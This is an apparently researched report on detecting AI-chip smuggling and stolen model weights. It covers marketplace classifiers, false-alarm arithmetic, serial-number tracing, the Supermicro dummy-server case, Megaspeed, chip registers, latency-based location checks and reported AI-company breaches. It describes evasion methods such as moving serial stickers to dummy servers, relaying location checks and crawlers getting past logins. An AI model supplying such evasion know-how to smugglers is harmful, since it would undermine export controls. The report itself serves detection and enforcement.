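Barbosa and colleagues avoided this problem by having GPT-4, a large language model, label a small, carefully chosen sample of ads. They used those labels to train a much smaller classifier that is cheap to run. To choose the sample, their method groups similar ads and tracks how often samples from each group have improved the classifier. It draws more from the groups that have helped most and occasionally tries the others. For animal products, this took 4,000 labels at about two cents each, whereas having GPT-4 label every ad would have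 cost roughly $14,000.

The animal-product classifier was tested on about 500 ads that experts had labelled by hand. Its precision, the share of flagged ads that really were for animal products, was 84 per cent. Its recall, the share of animal-product ads that it flagged, was 79 per cent. A classifier trained on ads chosen by keyword had a recall of only 61 per cent, because it learned to recognise little beyond the keywords. Adding photographs improved the results for leather goods but worsened them for animal products in general. All of these classifiers selected ads by type of product, not by legality, and criminologists and environmental scientists examined the results afterwards.

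Newer language models don't always do better than older methods. In *Detection of Illicit Content on Online Marketplaces using Large Language Models*, Tran, Nguyen and Wilson (2026) compared several classifiers on 4,178 texts from DUTA10K, a collection of pages from the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software. They fine-tuned (further trained) two small language models, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3, on labelled examples. The older methods included a support vector machine (SVM) that used word counts, with extra weight for words that are rare in other texts.

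The SVM correctly classified 90 per cent of the 418 test texts as illicit or lawful, and Llama 89 per cent. The difference is about four texts, which could easily be chance. BERT, a language model from 2018, had an average recall of 57 per cent across the illicit and lawful texts, when a program that gave every text the same answer would have scored 50. BERT's accuracy was 84 per cent, but accuracy can be high on this test because one answer is usually right.

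Llama had a clearer advantage over the SVM in sorting texts into 40 categories, such as illegal drugs or counterfeit credit cards. Tran and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. When every category counted equally, however rare, Llama scored 0.61 and the SVM 0.44. That suggests language models are worth their extra cost for unusual goods, as restricted chips would be on most sites. The evidence is limited, though, because the 418 texts average only about ten per category.

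*A Language Model-Driven Semi-Supervised Ensemble Framework for Illicit Market Detection* (Yazdanjue, Rakhshaninejad and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the places where chip sellers advertise. Its 21,575 documents come from the dark web, password-protected and unindexed sites, Telegram, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. Experts labelled 1,575 of them. The system is semi-supervised, meaning it also learned from the other 20,000. It predicted their labels, added its high-confidence predictions to the training data, retrained and repeated the process.

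The system works in two stages. First, three classifiers vote on whether a document offers something for sale, based on its text and details such as its layout and any email or Bitcoin addresses. Each classifier's vote has a weight proportional to its average uncertainty when wrong divided by its average uncertainty when right, so a classifier that is uncertain when wrong has more influence than one that is confidently wrong. Documents that pass go to three more classifiers, for drugs, weapons and stolen credentials.

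The complete system had an F1 score of 0.934 on its own test documents and 0.865 on a relabelled version of DUTA. The lower score better indicates how it would perform on an unfamiliar site. The system still depended heavily on the experts' labels, and its F1 score was 0.49 with a twentieth of the labelled training data and above 0.83 with half. A chip classifier built this way would probably need hundreds of labelled advertisements in several languages.

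A larger difficulty is that recognising a chip does little to show whether its sale is illegal. Recognising drugs or stolen passwords is nearly enough, because they are usually illegal to sell to anybody. King's College London's *A terrorist's stockroom*, a study of marketplace rules, describes the same problem with saltpetre, which people use both to cure meat and to make gunpowder. Software could probably learn to recognise an offer of a B300 server quite well, but not to tell whether the sale was legal. Stolen model weights are more like stolen credentials, since in both cases the seller offers a copied file that the owner never meant to sell. But Yazdanjue and colleagues' system has no category for weights, and there have been too few public offers to train it to recognise them.

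### Merging duplicates and linking sellers

Sellers repost the same offer for months, and brokers copy one another's offers. A program can easily find exact copies. To find near-copies, it can measure how many short runs of words two texts share, or shrink two photographs to tiny greyscale images and compare them. It should group the copies rather than delete them, because a reposted advertisement shows how long the seller has been active, and a shared photograph may connect several brokers to the same stock.

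Several accounts may also belong to one seller. A shared telephone number, messaging name or company registration is the best public evidence of this. Without one, software can compare writing styles. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (Saxena, 2026) applies this method to advertisements from seven darknet markets. It distinguishes between picking an advertisement's author from a fixed list of known sellers and judging whether two advertisements have the same author, even if the program has never seen that seller before. Someone monitoring chip listings would mostly need the second, because new accounts appear all the time.

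Saxena also studied escort advertisements, to help police find human traffickers. He used a shared telephone number as a proxy for a shared seller. Comparing every pair of ads would have taken too long, so his program retrieved the most similar ads for each one. He combined writing style with patterns in the photographs for ads from seven American cities, and his results suggest that both help identify the seller.

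Chip advertisements would probably be harder to match by writing style. Many consist of a model name, a price and a specification copied from the manufacturer, so they contain little of the seller's own writing. Two unrelated brokers who paste text from the same supplier could look like one person. Saxena warns that mistakes in this kind of work can lead to wrongful accusations and wants human investigators to oversee it. A match in style justifies looking for a shared address or bank account, but it is not enough to report two companies as one.

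### Why most alarms would be false

Illicit offers are a small share of what a hardware site contains, and this affects a monitor more than modest differences between classifiers do. Suppose that a monitor collects 1,000,000 hardware listings and that 1,000 of them are illicit, in the sense that the sale on offer would break the law. Suppose also that the classifier has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, so it wrongly flags one lawful listing in a hundred. It would flag:

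0.90 × 1,000 = 900 illicit listings

0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 lawful listings

Its precision would be 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990), or about 8 per cent, so roughly eleven of every twelve flagged listings would be false alarms. At five minutes a listing, one reviewer would need about 900 hours, or half a working year, to read them all.

The assumed false-positive rate of 1 per cent is probably optimistic. Barbosa and colleagues' classifier for animal products wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of irrelevant ads. Its precision was still 84 per cent because about one in five test ads was relevant. In a million ads of which only one in 1,000 was relevant, the same classifier would flag 792 relevant ads and about 38,000 irrelevant ones, for a precision of 2 per cent. More than half of the documents that experts labelled for Yazdanjue and colleagues offered something for sale, so the scores published in that study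 would fall similarly on an ordinary shopping site.

Other details in a listing can raise the precision, which is easiest to calculate using odds. Before the classifier runs, the odds that a listing is illicit are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by 90 (the recall divided by the false-alarm rate), raising them to about 1 to 11. Each further clue multiplies the odds again by the share of true alarms with that clue divided by the share of false alarms with it. Nobody has published these shares for chip listings, so the figures below are invented to show how the calculation works.

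| Clue in a flagged listing | True alarms with the clue | False alarms with the clue | Odds multiplied by | Precision among flagged listings with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller or goods in China or a transit country | 80% | 20% | 4 | 26% |
| Several servers on offer | 40% | 8% | 5 | 31% |
| Delivery offered to a restricted destination | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 78% |
| No manufacturer's warranty | 75% | 30% | 2.5 | 18% |

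An offer to deliver to Russia is the strongest clue here because few lawful sellers of advanced chips would make one, but most illicit sellers do not mention a destination. The missing warranty is the weakest clue. Grey-market sellers may offer only a personal guarantee because manufacturers usually support goods sold through their own dealers, but honest sellers of used equipment may do the same.

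If the location, quantity and warranty clues were independent, having all three would multiply the odds that a flagged listing is illicit by 50, and precision would be 82 per cent. But only 216 of the original 1,000 illicit listings would have all three. In practice the clues are not independent, so multiplying their three ratios exaggerates the evidence. For example, a dealer in Hong Kong is more likely than one in Ohio to sell in bulk without a warranty, whether or not the sale is legal.

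Ranking listings by these clues therefore makes more sense than discarding every listing that lacks one. Reviewers can start at the top and stop when they run out of time. The ranking should also reflect the size of the offer, since forty servers matter more than one card, even if the card is a little more suspicious.

Reviewing sellers rather than single listings also saves time. In Barbosa and colleagues' data on leather goods, 8,347 sellers had placed 15,606 relevant ads, and the top 100 sellers had placed a fifth of those ads. Criminologists examined those 100 sellers and found that about two-thirds were selling products potentially made from protected species.

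A seller's name can matter more than anything in the advertisement. Project Alpha's *The great takedown* (2014) describes how Alibaba removed Sinotech (Dalian) Carbon & Graphite, a Chinese company that the US government had designated as a front for a supplier to Iran's missile programme. A classifier would have rated its products as ordinary, but comparing seller names with the US sanctions list would have identified the company immediately. This check produces few false alarms, apart from those caused by similar company names, but it misses front companies the government has not yet discovered.

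The reviewer then confirms that the listing offers a chip rather than an accessory or rented time on one, reads the seller's other advertisements, and decides whether to ask for more evidence, such as a serial number. To estimate how many illicit listings the classifier misses, someone must also read a sample of those it did not flag. In the example, the unflagged listings would include 100 illicit ones among about 989,000 others, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 10,000 on average to find one. The operators of a monitor are therefore unlikely to know its recall.

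### The lawful used server

These clues are least reliable for used servers. Data centres replace their hardware every few years, and companies that fail or change plans sell theirs sooner. A legitimate seller may have no connection to Nvidia and want to sell twenty identical, out-of-warranty H100 servers quickly, so its listing could look exactly like a smuggler's.

Some sellers also break the rules through ignorance. *Used Goods, New Risks*, a study of second-hand trade in sensitive equipment, notes that resellers may not know the export laws that apply to it. Such sellers have no reason to disguise their listings and may even ship to a forbidden buyer by ordinary courier, so an open, honest advertisement for used goods can still lead to an illegal sale.

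### Hidden, disguised and false offers

A crawler can follow a public Telegram channel, but not a private chat or an invitation-only group unless someone lets an investigator in. Yazdanjue and colleagues' crawler had tools for getting past logins and tests meant to block automated visitors. A police force or company that copied this approach would have to consider the site's terms of use, the law on unauthorised access, and the privacy of people not involved in the trade.

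Sellers also change their wording when they think someone is watching, so keyword lists and classifiers trained on old advertisements become less effective. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they used a fixed dataset and did not test their models on deliberately disguised wording. Reviewers can slow the decline in a classifier's performance by regularly labelling new examples and retraining it.

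Other sellers describe the product plainly but misrepresent its purpose. eeNews Europe reported in March 2026 that Alibaba had removed drone listings and suspended the sellers after someone alerted it. The same airframe could carry survey cameras or serve as a weapon, so the seller's description was poor evidence of how the buyer would use it.

The classifier will rank fraudulent offers highly. A swindler who has no chips wants the advertisement to be found, and will probably state the model, quantity and quick delivery more clearly than a cautious smuggler would. Copied photographs and prices far below the market are signs of fraud, but a used card can also be cheap for honest reasons. The platform may want to remove a fraudulent offer as quickly as a real one, but an export-control investigator who spends a month on it will learn nothing about smuggling.

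### What outsiders and platforms can see

Journalists, researchers and chip makers generally see only what any visitor sees, which is the advertisement, the public profile and perhaps some reviews. The site's operator also has registration details, payment records, deleted listings, the internet addresses people log in from, and private messages, unless encryption prevents it from reading them. It can sometimes use these records to link accounts that look unrelated to an outsider, for example when both are paid into the same bank account.

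Several published systems depend on such records. *Self-supervised Graph Representation Learning for Black Market Account Detection* (2022) describes one for WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app. The system connects two accounts if they belong to the same chat group, are direct friends or have paid each other, then looks for black-market accounts in the resulting network. *Detecting problematic transactions in a consumer-to-consumer e-commerce network* (Kodate et al., 2019) uses data from Mercari, a Japanese marketplace that employed two of the paper's authors. An outside researcher could not have repeated either study from public pages.

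A platform also has far more listings to check. According to *Spam Review Detection with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), the Chinese second-hand site Xianyu had more than a billion items from over ten million users. At that scale, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean ten million false alarms. The study's spam filter judged each comment using information about its author and the item, along with patterns across the site.

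Outsiders' one advantage is that they can compare different sites and public records, as WireScreen did with Runli. Alibaba's own records would have covered only Runli's storefront. Lee and colleagues recommend closer cooperation between marketplaces and export-compliance officials for sensitive goods. For chips, BIS would have to take part, because it knows which transactions it has licensed and US law generally keeps that information confidential.

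## How an offered chip can be traced to its last lawful sale

A serial number in a photograph is weak evidence that the seller has the chip, but an investigator can use it to find much better records. Nvidia knows which company it shipped each chip to, that company knows which server it put the chip in and who bought that server, and the buyer should know what happened next. Because a smuggler has a strong motive to lie about the supplier, the investigator traces the chip forward from the factory until the records end.

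### The numbers on the hardware

AI chips come on cards, which plug into a slot in an ordinary server, or on modules, which technicians bolt to a board that holds eight. Each card or module has a serial number, which the maker prints on a label and stores in the electronics. The company that builds the server gives the server a separate serial number, so an eight-chip server has at least nine numbers worth recording.

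Nvidia's driver, the software that lets a computer use the chip, includes a command that displays the stored serial number. It also displays a UUID (universally unique identifier), a longer number that isn't printed on any label. Peeling off a sticker changes neither number. However, a screenshot of this output is weak evidence because anyone can edit the text.

Newer chips also have a cryptographic identity, which is much harder to fake. During manufacture, Nvidia puts a secret key inside the chip and certifies a matching public key. To check the chip, a computer sends it a random number, the chip signs that number with its secret key, and the computer verifies the signature with the public key. The number is different each time, so a seller cannot reuse an old signature. A correct signature proves that the chip is genuine and running, but not where it is or who owns it. The H100 already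 has such a key, but TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia's monitoring software makes this check only on Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin.

| Identifier | How to read it | If someone swaps the labels | If someone moves the module to another server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server serial number | Label, and usually the server's management software | The label misleads, the stored copy remains | Stays with the old server |
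| Card or module serial number | Label, and Nvidia's driver | The label misleads, the stored copy remains | Moves with the module |
| UUID | Nvidia's driver | Unaffected | Moves with the module |
| Cryptographic identity | A signed answer to a random number | Unaffected | Moves with the module |

The last column matters because smugglers seem to bring loose modules into China and have them built into servers there, as the advertisements for banned chips in Chinese-built servers suggested. The original server's serial number is then useless. A skilled workshop could also solder the processor onto a new board, which would leave the module's serial number behind. The secret key would still identify the chip because it is inside the processor.

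### Following one number

Suppose a dealer in Shenzhen advertises an eight-chip H200 server with a photo, taken with the cover off, in which the serial number on one module is readable. An investigator would need four sets of records to trace that number.

The first record is Nvidia's shipment record, which shows whether the serial number exists, which product it belongs to, and which server builder received the module and when. If the module is advertised as an H200 but the number belongs to an older A100, the seller has mislabelled it or copied the wrong picture. If the number does belong to an H200, the investigator knows that a real H200 with that number left the factory, but not whether the seller has it.

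The server builder's production record should link the module to a specific server and sales order. If the photograph also shows a server serial number that differs from the one in the record, someone has probably rebuilt or relabelled the machine. Tom's Hardware notes that individual chips become much harder to trace once they are installed in complete systems. A builder that recorded only the server's serial number could not connect the photographed module to a customer.

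If the builder sold the server through a distributor, the distributor has the invoice, the delivery address and any statement by the customer about how it would use the server. These documents name the first buyer, but they do not prove that the buyer was who it claimed to be or that its statement was true.

The investigator then asks the first buyer to show the server. If it is there and the module returns the right number when switched on, the dealer in Shenzhen copied the number. If the buyer has resold the server, the investigator uses the resale invoice to find the next owner and asks again. If the buyer can produce neither the server nor an invoice, the sale to that buyer is the last one on record, and the buyer has to explain what happened afterwards.

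That last recorded sale may not have been lawful either. The Wire China reports that a man named Hsu agreed, through a company called Hao Global, to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million. Lenovo said this was an ordinary sale within the United States to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nothing in the court documents indicates that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Tracing one of those chips would have led quickly to Hao Global, but Lenovo's record of the customer would have been false.

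No single company has the full record of a chip's sales. When the US government asked Nvidia how its chips were reaching China, Nvidia had to ask Dell and Supermicro, according to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, later told senators that diversion probably happens through "our customer's customer's customer", Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports. US law generally requires exporters to keep their records for five years, and BIS can demand to see them. Journalists can only request them, and BIS may need a foreign government's help to get records from a distributor abroad.

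### The labels in the Supermicro case

If US prosecutors are right about the Supermicro case, an inspector who trusts labels can look at evidence of smuggling and miss it. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced the indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server builder Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

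According to the indictment, a company in South-East Asia posed as the customer for servers that the three meant to send to China. The servers travelled from the United States through Taiwan to South-East Asia, then to China in unmarked boxes. Prosecutors allege that the company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

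The intermediary still had to show inspectors the servers it had supposedly kept. Prosecutors say the defendants filled warehouse space with thousands of non-working replicas. Fox News reports that surveillance video allegedly shows them using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the replicas and their boxes before a Commerce Department inspection. An inspector comparing the stickers with Supermicro's shipping list would have found every number in the right place.

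Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The indictment accuses him of helping to stage the dummies in December 2025 and of lying to a Commerce Department officer, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The allegations against the other two defendants, Liaw and Chang, remain unproven. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial to March 2027. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, and an inquiry led by its independent directors reported finding no evidence that senior management knew of the scheme, according to Gerut's (2026) *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*.

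Gerut also describes an earlier internal inquiry, in 2024, that reviewed eleven of Supermicro's export transactions and found no sign of diversion. If the indictment's dates are right, the scheme was already under way. Such a review can easily miss diversion, because a diverted server may have the same paperwork as one sold honestly, and somebody may have to check the server itself to tell the difference.

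Switching the machines on would have exposed the dummies. An inspector does not need to test them all. If a fraction *f* of the machines are fake and the inspector tests *n* chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is:

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If one machine in ten is a dummy, testing 22 gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. If they are all dummies, one test is enough. The inspector must choose which machines to test, since a smuggler would switch on only the few real ones. The test should also compare the number stored in the electronics with the shipping record, because otherwise a smuggler could use cheaper working servers as dummies.

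An inspector also needs the builder's help to know which numbers to expect. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November 2026 that Supermicro had given only limited cooperation to the country's own investigation. The company replied it had been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*.

### Counting what Megaspeed bought

Investigators can also look for missing chips without starting from an advertisement, by comparing what a company bought with what it has. Accountants call this reconciliation. For a data-centre company, the calculation is:

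unexplained chips = chips bought − chips installed − chips in storage or transit − chips lawfully resold, returned or scrapped

The most disputed example is the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Crypto News Navigator reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. The figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the firm Big Trade Data. Bloomberg's reporting, as summarised by Epoch AI, suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported.

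A gap of that size needs explaining, but the cause may be innocent. The customs records cover Indonesia as well as Malaysia, so a count of the Malaysian sites alone would fall below the customs total even without smuggling. New servers can also spend months in crates while a data centre waits for electricity. A fair comparison would use a single date, include every site and match individual serial numbers. Otherwise the owner could move the same servers between sites ahead of the inspectors.

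Outsiders can use a data center's power capacity to estimate roughly how many chips it could run. In April 2026 a Malaysian landlord ended Megaspeed's contract and gave its 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 68.4 megawatts could run only about 55,000 H100s at full load, even if no power went to cooling. Running 136,000 would take about 170 megawatts, and the Blackwell chips that made up more than half of Megaspeed's imports need more power each. Megaspeed may have had other sites, so the calculation does not show that any chips were missing, but it gives an inspector good reason to ask where the rest were.

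Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang defended the company in autumn 2026, saying of Nvidia's checks that "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". HeadTopics' *Nvidia Executives Face Senate Scrutiny Over Megaspeed Chip Sales* reports that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's Malaysian sites and found no evidence of diversion. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese companies linked to Megaspeed had installed smuggled Nvidia chips at a data centre in Shanghai. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren said Huang could have counted every chip only "with his eyes closed" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

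Huang was more cautious at that hearing, saying he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, but that recent reports raised further questions and Nvidia would keep investigating, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, more than a year before Huang publicly defended the company.

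Nvidia has not published a list that matches serial numbers to sites, so nobody outside the company can test its count. Nvidia is also not a neutral auditor, because it sold the chips. US and Singaporean authorities are still investigating, and neither has established that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

### A register of chips and their owners

If one agency held the records now scattered among makers, builders and distributors, it could trace a chip by its serial number in minutes. Grunewald and Fist propose that BIS build such a database and require owners to keep it up to date. Their working paper includes a draft regulation modelled on an existing reporting rule for thermal-imaging cameras.

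Under the draft, an owner who moves or sells more than 100 controlled chips in any three-month period must tell BIS if the move or sale involves a foreign place or company. The report is due by the end of the following month and must include each chip's serial number, which the draft defines as the most tamper-resistant identifier that someone can inspect on the device. It must also include the names, addresses and telephone numbers of the new owner and whoever runs the new location, and whether the owner has declared the chip lost. Moving chips to another building counts as a change of location even within the same company, but leasing them does not count as a change of ownership.

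Many small dealers would not have to report their sales, since a dealer could sell twelve eight-chip servers, or 96 chips, every quarter without reaching the threshold. Unfortunately, a smuggler could also avoid reporting by splitting sales among several shell companies. Grunewald and Fist assumed a range of sales per vendor for 2024 whose geometric midpoint is around 390 chips a quarter, well above the threshold, but a vendor at the bottom of the range would have sold only about 50.

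The rule would help even though a smuggler who sells above the threshold probably won't report either, because honest owners further up the chain would have reported their own sales. When a chip turned up in an advertisement, BIS could look up the last company that acknowledged owning it. That company would have to produce the chip or admit to an unreported transfer, which would be a violation and much easier to prove than a smuggling conspiracy. A false report would also leave written evidence.

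Grunewald and Fist expect the cost to be small, since large sellers already track this information and small ones have few sales to enter by hand. They believe BIS could introduce the rule under its existing powers and budget. Collecting spreadsheets may be cheap, but acting on them would take staff, and Grunewald and Fist counted only six BIS export-control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia.

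### Measuring distance by response time

A register records where an owner says a chip is. Location verification tests the claim by timing a message. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed answer takes to return. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so every millisecond of response time allows at most about 100 kilometres of distance:

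maximum distance in km ≈ 100 × response time in milliseconds

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply in 8 milliseconds. Over fibre, that puts the chip within about 800 kilometres, which is consistent with a data centre in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. Radio links can be faster than fibre, but even at the speed of light the reply could have come from no more than 1,200 kilometres away.

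A slow answer proves much less, because a chip that takes 30 milliseconds to respond could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, far enough to be in Hong Kong, or it could be in Malaysia on a congested network. The method can therefore show that a chip is outside China but not that it is inside. An owner who repeatedly gets slow answers would need another landmark or a visit from an inspector.

Landmarks must also be close to the chips. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could show that a local chip is outside China only if the chip's reply arrived within about 1.5 milliseconds. Routers and the chip's own processing can easily take longer than that. The tester can subtract a delay that is known exactly, but each millisecond of uncertainty adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance.

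A smuggler might put a computer near the landmark to relay messages to a chip in Shenzhen. This would not help, because the computer lacks the secret key needed to sign the answer and must wait for the distant chip to do it. But the test has to require a signed answer from each chip. If it accepted one answer for a whole server room, one chip left behind in Malaysia could make hundreds in China appear to be there too.

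### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

Congress has moved close to requiring a check of this kind. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It was not yet law in early December because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

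The Chip Security Act may not require location verification. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would require the Commerce Secretary to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware or hardware, but periodic on-site audits would also qualify. The May 2025 version set a six-month deadline, while the committee's text allows a year. The bill would also require chip makers to pass on credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

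Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that periodic audits give an owner time to move incriminating equipment. She wants inspections to be random or at very short notice. The Supermicro indictment supports her objection, since the defendants allegedly had time to prepare for the inspectors. If Commerce accepted scheduled audits that relied on printed labels, the new law would leave the same weakness in place.

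In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

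Nvidia's product is better evidence than Foster's recollection. Its Fleet Intelligence software became generally available in May 2026. Customers install a program on each server that sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud service. Reuters had earlier reported that Nvidia used response times to estimate which country a chip was in. In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring the software for cloud companies in South-East Asia that wanted to become official partners. On 30 November, it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

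The software covered more than 100,000 chips by then, but Nvidia had disclosed no penalties for refusing it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia had also given no deadline and no exact method for checking locations during audits. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, the total was about 22 million H100-equivalents. Even if every covered chip were a B300, worth about two and a half H100s, the software would cover only about 1 per cent of that total.

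A smuggler can also leave the program off. Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made it unlikely to work as an anti-smuggling control, but its use was optional at the time. Under a mandate, a customer with 5,000 chips on its invoices and only 4,000 in its reports would have to account for the other 1,000. A mandate would not help trace chips that a shell company bought from a distributor and never put in a data centre.

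### Privacy, security and cost

Customers may not want the chip maker to know what they are doing. The timing test reveals little, only that a chip answered and roughly how far it could be from the landmark. Grunewald and Fist also let the owner decide when to run the test, although BIS could make regular proof of location a condition of importing chips. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including each chip's power use and workload, from which a supplier could infer how well a customer's business is doing. Nvidia wants this data to help operators find faults and wasted capacity, but a government that only needs to know which country a chip is in doesn't need most of it.

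A central register would be even more sensitive, because it would list the addresses of most of the world's advanced chips, which would be useful to spies and thieves as well as inspectors. BIS could reduce the danger by keeping the addresses private and giving outsiders only a yes-or-no answer about a serial number. Grunewald and Fist's draft has owners submit their spreadsheets by email, which would be a security concern.

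Security engineers also worry about any program that connects an AI data centre to an outside company, because an attacker might use it to get in. Nvidia replies that customers can inspect the program's source code, that the program only reads data, and that the company cannot use it to switch a chip off. Some secure sites allow no outside connections, so they would need inspections instead.

The lack of a remote switch reassures honest customers, but it also lets a diverted chip keep working after Nvidia has located it. Nvidia can still refuse to repair the chip. Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that Nvidia argues smuggling schemes are often short-lived because diverted servers receive no official support or software updates. The lack of support probably lowers the price a careful buyer will pay, but it has not stopped the trade. Independent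 workshops can repair some faults, and a buyer can use parts from one server to fix another.

Refusing to service diverted chips also deprives investigators of evidence. A repair request gives Nvidia a serial number, a fault report from a machine in use, and often an address, which is better evidence than most advertisements provide. Once owners of diverted chips know that Nvidia will turn them away, they stop asking. Nvidia could still compare any requests it receives with its shipment records and report mismatches to BIS before replying.

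### What a marketplace can check

None of the systems described here lets a marketplace enter an AI chip's serial number and learn whether someone has diverted it. Fleet Intelligence sends its data to the operator and to Nvidia. The BIS database is still a proposal, and the draft rule for it doesn't provide for marketplaces to search it. A marketplace could have a private arrangement with a chip maker. Some server builders let anyone look up a server's warranty by serial number, which may confirm the model and the warranty dates but not whether the owner is allowed to sell the server to a particular buyer.

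A marketplace could ask everyone selling an AI server for its serial numbers, keep them out of the public listing so that scammers cannot copy them, and check whether the same number appears under two accounts. A match would mean that two brokers were offering the same server, that the server had changed hands, or that one seller had made up the number.

If BIS or Nvidia offered a yes-or-no check, as registers of stolen art and phones do, the marketplace could run it before publishing a listing. A warning would justify holding the listing while someone asked for proof of purchase. A clean result would mean only that nobody had reported the chip. The servers in the Supermicro case would have passed the check for as long as the inspectors believed they were still in the warehouse.

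## How stolen model weights have surfaced and been taken down

An inspector can detect missing servers by counting them, but a laboratory whose weights have been copied still has the original file, so it usually learns of the theft from its computer logs or from people who find the copy online. In the three best-known leaks, someone posted the weights for anyone to download for free. Public reporting from 2025 and 2026 describes several thefts from AI companies, but apparently no confirmed theft or sale of a leading laboratory's complete weights.

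### Thefts reported in 2025 and 2026

The closest case is the hacking of Fireworks AI, a company that runs and adapts AI models for more than 10,000 customers. In early October 2026, intruders used stolen internal credentials to access customer accounts. The company admitted that, for a limited set of accounts, the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). A Chinese news report describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights (杨, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, 2026). Later that month, according to Greig (*AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026), criminals reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider and exposed more customer data.

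Fireworks mainly serves open-weight models, so the unfinished models were probably customers' adaptations of published ones. Such an adaptation can still be a valuable secret if a company trained it on private documents. Fireworks blamed a group that sells stolen access to language models, so the intruders may not have been after the weights. Engadget's *Uber drivers' information stolen in a third-party hack* reports that it is unclear whether anyone has sold or leaked the stolen material.

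Google's threat-intelligence researchers found that attackers were also stealing proprietary AI models, prompts and research in sectors including healthcare, pharmaceuticals, media and government, according to Techzine. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) dates Google's report to 8 September 2026. If a hospital's diagnostic model appeared on a forum, few people outside the hospital would recognise it.

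Companies that host AI models are attractive targets because they store so many of them. In 2024, researchers from the security firm Wiz broke into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core to test their defences. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) reports that the researchers reached millions of confidential files, including customers' models. They reported the flaws to the three companies, which fixed them.

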